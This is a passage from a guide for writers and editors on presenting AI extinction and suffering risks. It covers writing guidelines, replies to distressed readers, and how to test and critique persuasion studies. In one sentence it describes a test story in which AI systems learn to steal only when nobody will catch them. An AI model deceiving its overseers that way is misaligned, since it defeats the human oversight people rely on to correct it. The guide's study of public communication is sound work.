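Many gloomy people hold the first belief and would never hurt anyone. Someone who held all three might try to sabotage efforts to prevent extinction, or do something worse. Vollmer and colleagues already argue against the second belief, and they regard the third as central to effective altruism. That leaves the first belief, which a writer on suffering risks could easily spread by accident.

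Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people read an article and one in ten comes away thinking the future will be bad. If one in a hundred of those people also holds the second belief, and one in a hundred of that smaller group holds the third, ten readers hold all three. Most of the ten will still do nothing, but a calmer article that convinced half as many people that the future will be bad would leave five such readers.

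Vollmer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they didn't know of any specific case of such aggression. They also expected any attempt to cause extinction to fail or backfire, and probably to increase suffering. The guidelines were therefore a precaution, and partly a way to protect the reputation of people who work on s-risks. They contain four rules:

- Write so that nobody is likely to come away contemplating human extinction as a solution. This usually means discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks, and not how bad the future might be overall.
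- Include some of the best arguments against your own view and describe them fairly.
- Encourage cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
- Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

The fourth rule covers real suffering, possible future suffering and vivid accounts of dystopias. It advises care because graphic descriptions may lead people to make rash, emotional decisions that do harm, and may distort readers' sense of how likely an outcome is. There is some evidence for the second reason, since imagining an event can make it seem more probable. The guidelines offer no evidence for the first, though it is plausible that a horrified person thinks less carefully.

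Graphic descriptions can show how bad an experience would be, but Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to use them only when they are essential to the main point, and to add caveats. Such descriptions are almost never essential in a general article about AI.

A checklist at the end turns the rules into questions for a writer:

- Could you get most of the benefit by writing about ways to reduce the risk?
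- Is a new article worth the danger, given what other people have already published?
- Could you write it together with somebody who disagrees with you?
- Might your least sophisticated reader think the future is worse than you do, or that extinction would be an improvement?
- Have you been fair to other views, and has anyone who holds them read the draft?

The question about the least sophisticated reader is the most useful one for a newspaper editor. Vollmer and colleagues also ask writers to consider how an idea might change as people pass it on. "Some futures would be worse than extinction" can easily become "extinction wouldn't be so bad" by the time it reaches a third person.

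Both the guidelines and the advice about fear appeals favor practical remedies. Vollmer and colleagues want to prevent desperate acts, while Witte wants to keep readers from giving up, but a believable remedy should help with both.

### What the other side agreed to

*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) is a companion document for people whose main aim is to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a priority. Several organisations, including 80,000 Hours, endorsed the document, as did well-known individuals such as the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

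| | Writers who focus on suffering | Writers who focus on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Avoid suggesting that it will be bad overall | Avoid suggesting that all will be well if humanity survives |
| Moral assumptions | Present good arguments against their own view and mention how widely people accept them | Point out when a claim assumes that it is good for many happy generations to exist |
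| The other side's work | Consider mentioning efforts to prevent extinction | Mention ways to prevent vast suffering, if the audience is likely to be receptive |
| Extremism | Promote compromise and put vivid suffering in context | Mention moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone |

Beckstead recommends raising ways to prevent vast suffering only when the writer is comfortable with the idea, thinks it may help and is addressing people who are especially open to unusual ideas. A newspaper's general readership wouldn't meet the last condition. But writers can still follow the request to avoid implying that survival guarantees a good future. For example, an article about politics could say that "survival would not be enough if nobody could ever remove a dictator" without mentioning s-risks.

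Beckstead also warns that writing about matters of cosmic importance can encourage extremism. The warning applies to the main argument about AI too. A reader convinced that a company is about to kill everyone might also believe that good results justify anything. Writers who think the danger is that serious should be especially clear that it doesn't excuse violence.

### Do the guidelines silence people?

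Knutsson objects that such guidelines encourage writers to mention some moral views and keep quiet about others. He says the coordination took place behind the scenes while a lot of money was being granted, and that neither the funder nor the recipient would answer his questions. He thinks this has a corrupting influence on research and public debate. The guidelines link to one of his articles in their section on texts that might make readers contemplate extinction. He therefore isn't a neutral observer, but he also has more reason than most people to care about what the guidelines discourage.

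Another objection is that the bargain is unequal. Nearly everyone agrees that astronomical suffering would be terrible, so people who focus on existential risk give up little by mentioning it, while people who focus on suffering have to present arguments against their own values. This seems partly right. Beckstead does ask his side to admit moral assumptions, such as the value of creating happy future generations, but not to cite the strongest arguments against them.

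Defenders reply that the two documents make broadly similar requests and that balanced writing persuades more people. Both documents also put honesty first. Vollmer and colleagues tell writers to choose honesty over cooperation if they can't reconcile the two, and say that nobody has to lie or distort their views. Beckstead says his advice would be counterproductive if it led anyone to treat an idea as more plausible than they think it is, or to support a proposal they find unpromising.

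The promise of honesty answers only part of Knutsson's complaint, because a person can be honest and still say nothing. Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to reconsider publishing some texts and suggest circulating others privately among researchers. Both sets of guidelines also started as private documents, which made suspicion more likely. A public rule that anyone can criticise would be easier to defend.

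Readers can examine and reject the claim that extreme suffering might outweigh a great deal of happiness without reading a description of how the suffering would feel. An editor can therefore follow the rule on vivid suffering and cut the description without taking a side in the moral dispute. Cutting the claim itself because readers might draw a dangerous conclusion is a much more serious decision, and the editor should be able to explain it to the writer.

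### What to leave out and when to warn readers

It is usually possible to say how bad something would be without making the reader feel it. Compare these two sentences:

> Imagine waking up inside a machine, in agony, and realising that you can never die.

> If software can suffer, a company could run millions of programs that are in severe pain without knowing it.

The first sentence gives no cause for the suffering and no idea of how likely it is. It also puts the reader in the victim's place, so some people will think it might happen to them. That is much of what made Roko's basilisk frightening. The second sentence explains who would cause the suffering and why they might not stop it, and "severe pain" is enough to show that it would be terrible. This sentence still needs a caveat about likelihood.

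Descriptions of how long the pain lasts or what it does to a body are nearly always worth cutting, as is anything that invites readers to picture themselves or their children suffering. Writers should also leave out methods of causing harm, especially in a text that discusses whether some futures are worse than extinction. For example, readers need to know that a virus could kill people, but the text shouldn't explain how somebody might choose one.

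If a 700-word article needs a warning about one sentence, it is better to change the sentence. Longer pieces may have a good reason to describe suffering, and then a warning should tell people what is coming and what they can skip:

> The next section describes extreme suffering. You can skip it and still follow the rest of the argument.

A warning works only if readers can skip the section that follows without missing the main argument, which is another reason to explain that argument elsewhere. "Distressing content" is too vague to help anyone decide whether to read on, and "you won't be able to forget what you are about to read" entices people to continue. A film can give the warning aloud and show the time at which the section ends. A teacher can tell students a week in advance and offer a different reading. No warning in the text can help if the headline or preview picture is the most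 upsetting part, because people see those before they choose to read.

### What to ask readers to do

A reader who has just learned that AI could end civilisation will want to know what to do about it. "We must act before it's too late" increases the fear without answering the question. A better ending names one action that readers can take, and explains why the remedy might work:

> You can write to your MP to ask whether they would support independent inspections before companies build more powerful AI. One letter won't settle the matter, but governments already inspect nuclear power stations this way, so there is a precedent.

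Tannenbaum's evidence suggests that it is easier to persuade people to do something once, such as writing a letter, than to change their habits permanently. The comparison with nuclear power gives readers some reason to think inspections are possible. Admitting that one letter has little influence is also necessary, because readers who already know this will distrust a writer who pretends otherwise.

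An article should briefly explain the remedy, since the Doomsday readers lost confidence in safety tests. It helps to say what inspectors would look for and what would happen if a company failed a test. The article can also admit that tests might miss something, and add that a government could refuse permission when nobody can show that a system is safe.

Writers who don't want to campaign for anything can still tell readers about other people's efforts, such as research on controlling AI or a bill before parliament, and let them decide whether these are enough. Writers who think no remedy is likely to work shouldn't invent one to cheer people up. They can describe what would have to change, which is more useful to readers than despair.

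### When a reader is distressed

An editor who publishes something frightening should decide beforehand who will answer the letters. Most will come from people who are curious, angry or mildly worried. Occasionally somebody will write that they can't sleep or can't see the point of their studies any more. A short, personal answer is better than another article about probabilities:

> I'm sorry the article has kept you awake. The AI systems people use today can't do what it describes, and researchers disagree about whether future ones will. You can take a break from this subject without making the danger any worse. If you still can't sleep, or can't think about anything else, I'd encourage you to talk to someone you trust or see a doctor.

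The answer doesn't say that experts have everything under control, because the reader has just seen evidence that they don't. It also corrects the likely misunderstanding that today's systems are already this dangerous. If the reader is frightened of endless suffering, the editor can add that researchers think the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction. That won't comfort someone who is terrified of extinction, so the editor should find out what the reader is afraid of before replying.

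Other readers will ask whether they should leave university, spend their pension or decide not to have children. They may be treating a possibility as a certainty. Even if AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years, they would still have an 80% chance of needing the pension. An editor can point this out and suggest that readers not make irreversible decisions while they are frightened.

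If someone writes that they may kill themselves, the editor should respond to that before discussing AI. The editor should reply at once with the number of a local crisis line, and call the emergency services if the person seems to be in immediate danger. The editor should report any threat to hurt people at an AI company to the police. Vollmer and colleagues similarly ask members of their community to report anyone who seriously considers violence. If a reader only asks whether violence might be justified, the editor should say plainly that it isn't.

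## Testing whether readers took away the main argument

Many published tests measure how worried people become. Like a frightened letter to an editor, this shows that an article had an effect, but not whether most of its readers could explain why anyone worries about AI. After the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* described how news articles and videos had raised people's estimates of the risk, a commenter objected to measuring success by how many people had a new nightmare. Someone from the Observatory replied that this was unavoidable and that people have a right to know. That is a good reason to publish an article, but the writer can still check what readers learned from it.

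A piece that mentions an unfamiliar scenario has worked if most readers:

- can restate the main argument in their own words, including why a failure might be permanent
- can say what the scenario was meant to show
- don't take the scenario for a forecast
- find the text credible.

Readers can understand the argument and still disagree with it. Somebody who says "they think we couldn't take back control, but I think we'd notice in time" has understood it better than somebody who is terrified of killer robots. Fear is worth recording as a side effect. Campaigners will also want to know whether readers support the campaign's proposed law. That needs a separate question, because people can support a law without remembering the argument for it.

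### Ask a few outsiders to retell it

The easiest check is to give the piece to between five and ten people who resemble its intended readers and don't work on AI. They should see the headline and any pictures, but not know what the writer is checking. The next day, the writer calls them and asks what the article was about and why its author holds that view. If they mention the scenario, the writer can ask why it was included and whether the author expects it to happen. Finally, the writer asks whether they believed the article.

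It helps to wait a day before asking readers what the main argument was, because people who have just finished reading can repeat sentences they didn't understand. The writer should also note their exact words, since it is easy to fill in the gaps in a vague answer.

| What to listen for | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Nobody can reliably control such AI, and a failure could be permanent | One of these | Neither |
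| Purpose of the scenario | An example of the right step | Mentions it but can't say why it was there | Thinks it was the whole point |
| Forecast or possibility | One way things could go | Not sure | Thinks the author predicts it |
| Credibility | Takes it seriously, even if they disagree | Believes parts of it | Thinks it is invented or an advertisement |

Here are two invented retellings of the paragraph about companies and governments that no longer need workers:

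> They're building AI they can't really control, and we might not be able to undo it. Like, if nobody needed workers, a strike wouldn't do anything. Not everyone thinks that'll happen, though.

> It said AI is going to take all the jobs, and then the government won't listen to us any more.

The first answer gets full marks on the top three rows and the second gets none, although the second speaker remembers the scenario quite well and might score highly on a survey of concern about AI. If several people answer like the second, the writer should shorten the scenario or cut it. If readers remember the lack of control but think engineers would fix any problem, the writer should revise the sentence about permanence.

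Seven people are enough to find a common misunderstanding. If 40% of all readers would mistake the scenario for a forecast, the chance that at least one of the seven will is 1 − 0.6⁷, or about 97%. If only 10% would, the chance is about 52%. But seven people can't show which of two versions is better, because a difference of five correct retellings to four could easily be luck.

### A randomised test of the three paragraphs

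To compare versions, an editor needs many more readers and has to assign the versions at random. For example, three groups could each read one of the three paragraphs about compulsory inspections: the one with no scenario, the one with three, or the one with a single scenario tied to permanence. A fourth group should read an unrelated control text of the same length, such as an explanation of how canal locks work. Many people had already heard about AI and extinction by the autumn of 2026, and the control group shows how many could explain the argument without reading any of the paragraphs.

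Some control texts are unrelated to the topic being studied, while others support the same conclusion as the text being tested. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial on AI and work whose control group would watch a video about the Coase theorem, an idea from economics. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, the control group chatted with an AI about topics like cats and dogs. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a trial on science funding, had two comparison groups. One worked with an AI to write a story unrelated to policy, and the other read a story designed to win support for science, about a girl whose cancer had been cured. If people were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the story about the girl should have prompted it too. The version without a scenario has a similar use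 in the test of the three paragraphs, because it makes the same case for inspections as the version with one.

The test could run like this:

1. Ask people how much they already know about the subject.
2. Assign each person at random to one of the four texts.
3. Give them a few minutes of unrelated questions, and don't let them go back to the text.
4. Ask them to explain in two or three sentences why some people think more capable AI could end in catastrophe.
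5. Ask what the scenario was for, whether the author expects it to happen, how credible the text was, whether they support inspections and how afraid they feel.
6. Have two people score the explanations separately, without telling them who read what.

The open question has to come before the others because an answer option such as "it could be permanent" would tell people the argument. Scorers will sometimes guess which text a person read, because an explanation that mentions strikes probably came from the single-scenario version. A strict scoring rule leaves them less room to favour one version. For example, an explanation could count as correct only if it mentions both the lack of reliable control and the possibility that nobody could reverse a failure.

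All the texts should appear under the same headline and without a publisher's name. In a follow-up by the Existential Risk Observatory, articles and videos from more trusted outlets tended to raise awareness more. But each outlet's item was different, so it is unclear how much of this was due to trust.

### How many readers the test needs

Suppose half the readers of one version can restate the argument, and the editor wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% with another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding a real one. The number of readers needed for each version is then:

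n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

n = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last is the difference squared. A slightly stricter formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target.

With 390 people in each group, the measured gap between two equally good versions would exceed seven percentage points in either direction only one time in 20. If one version really were ten points better, the measured gap would exceed seven points about 80% of the time. Groups of this size would also be large enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40%, which matters because extra scenarios might make the argument harder to remember.

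Four groups of 390 people make 1,560 in total. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes nearly 1,600 people in each group.

The editor should also decide beforehand which comparison matters most. The obvious choice is to compare the version without a scenario to the version with a single scenario, since either could reasonably go in the paper. Testing all three pairs of paragraphs at the 5% level would give more than a one in ten chance of a false alarm. A stricter threshold avoids this but requires about 515 people in each group.

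### What went wrong in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts polled around 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. The researchers called it a "small and scrappy poll", and it is most useful for showing what can go wrong.

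In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers think estimates fell because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they left these out in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. They didn't assign the counterarguments at random, so another difference between the rounds may have caused the change, but their explanation is plausible.

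The version with a single scenario includes a caveat that some researchers expect people to notice in time. If the editor measured success by how concerned readers were, this fair caveat might look like a mistake, which is awkward for honest writers. But a reader who becomes less worried after hearing a good objection may be reasoning well. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would at least let readers judge both.

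In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The answer format seems to have made a bigger difference. People gave noticeably lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. With a slider, many more people changed their answer in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A trial should therefore use one format for everyone, and researchers should not compare its percentages with those from a survey that used a different format.

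The control argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from bottom for raising people's estimates but third from top for being compelling. A reader of AI Impacts' post pointed out that people may have meant it was a compelling argument about music. It would be better to ask how strong a reason the argument gives for thinking that AI threatens humanity. Another reader didn't know how bad "substantially disempowered" was supposed to be, and testing a scenario about lost influence could cause the same confusion.

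The arguments ranked roughly as follows by how much they raised estimates:

| Position | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Top | People's own goals going wrong, catastrophic tools, and change that is too fast |
| Middle | AI as a second species, capable AI with bad goals, and human inferiority |
| Near the bottom | AI that nobody can see inside, the sheer size of AI's effects, competition among many AIs, and the music control |
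| Last | Expert opinion |

People read in the argument that experts put the chance of extinction at something like 5%, but the average first estimate in the survey was 24% and the median was 11%. Many people who trusted the experts would have had to lower their estimate. A higher figure might have led them to raise it, so the result doesn't show that writers should stop quoting experts.

The whole ranking is uncertain because the samples were small. About 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, and only about 16 of those 45 changed their answer.

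### An audience that was already worried

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed objections for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

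Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The ranges are also wide, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to hear a talk about extinction may respond very differently from people who come across the subject in a newspaper. The results also exclude half the audience. If nobody in that half changed their mind, the average rise across the room would be about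 three points instead of six.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the argument. Although the poll was anonymous, people may have felt they ought to report more worry after an hour with a worried speaker. Some might have given a different answer the second time anyway. The organisers could have asked a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. That would have removed the effect of answering twice, but not the social pressure.

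Newcomers' estimates moved most. Nine of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might have realised how little they knew before, so the talk could have affected which group they put themselves in. The survey also didn't ask anyone to explain the argument, so a person who left convinced that extinction was 90% likely might not have been able to say why.

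The Existential Risk Observatory's early tests, on 500 Americans and Dutch people, also had no control group. The researchers counted anyone whose estimate rose as a success and anyone whose estimate fell as showing no effect. By that rule, an article with no effect would still seem to work on some readers, because people's answers vary anyway. In the AI Impacts survey, the same rule would have counted 20% of people as successes and ignored the 15% who moved the other way.

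### Wilson's pilot

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. After an average of about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. He concluded that a short explanation can easily influence people.

Wilson used no control text, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family. The uneven answer options are a bigger problem. People could choose "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned", which Wilson scored from −1 to 3. Someone who answered at random would be "more concerned" 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. The actual average was 1.5. Most people probably didn't answer at random, but a scale with equal numbers of "less concerned" and "more concerned" options would have been a fairer test.

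A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88, and an explanation of how AI takes its goals literally scored lowest, at 1.24. Differences this large between the four texts would appear by chance about 18% of the time. With 25 people per text, Wilson could reliably have detected only a very large difference, roughly 50% versus 85%. His text about expert opinion came second for concern, but AI Impacts' came last, which is another reason not to rely on either ranking.

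The story is also a poor test of gradual disempowerment. In Wilson's version, AI systems learn to steal only when nobody will catch them, so readers may have been reacting to the deceit rather than to people becoming unnecessary.

He paid only $125.71 for 80 participants, though, or about $1.57 each. At that price, 1,560 people would cost about $2,450, and a longer survey might cost two or three times as much. A campaign that plans to show a message to millions of people can afford that.

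### What is left after a month

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial that measures how a text about AI catastrophe affects readers weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments don't fill this gap. The Observatory said in 2023 that it had examined only short-term effects and called for longer studies.

Trials on other subjects suggest that much of an effect can disappear:

- In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but only about a third of the effect was left a week later.
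- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a political conversation with an AI remained after a month.
- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Some effects last much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations tailored to each person's reasons reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an older experiment that is closer to reading an article. People who read a news story in favour of regulating hog farms were 24 points more supportive than people who read one against it, and the gap was 25 points three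 weeks later. The gap may have lasted because they heard little else about hog farms in the meantime, whereas readers of an article about AI will hear much more about AI.

All these studies measured attitudes, and people may forget an explanation faster or more slowly than they change their minds. But if a ten-point advantage shrank to four points after a month, a trial with 390 people in each group would have about a 20% chance of detecting the four-point difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,450 people in each group. A small trial that finds no difference after a month therefore can't show that the article had no lasting effect.

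Some participants won't come back for a follow-up survey. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), between 8% and 20% of each group had dropped out after two months. To finish with 390 people after losing 20%, a trial has to start with 488. Uneven dropout between groups is worse than high dropout, because if the most frightened readers of one version don't return, that version will seem less frightening than it was. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) presented its second survey as an unrelated study at least four weeks later. It got 82% of people back, with no sign that some groups had lost more than others.

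The second survey also needs new questions. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), Americans seemed to keep some of their improvement at judging claims after a week, but this was because they had seen some of the claims before. If the first survey asks people to explain why AI might be dangerous, the second could describe a friend who says that engineers will fix any problem, and ask how the article's author would reply. An editor who can't afford a second survey can ask the seven outsiders the same question a month after they read the piece.
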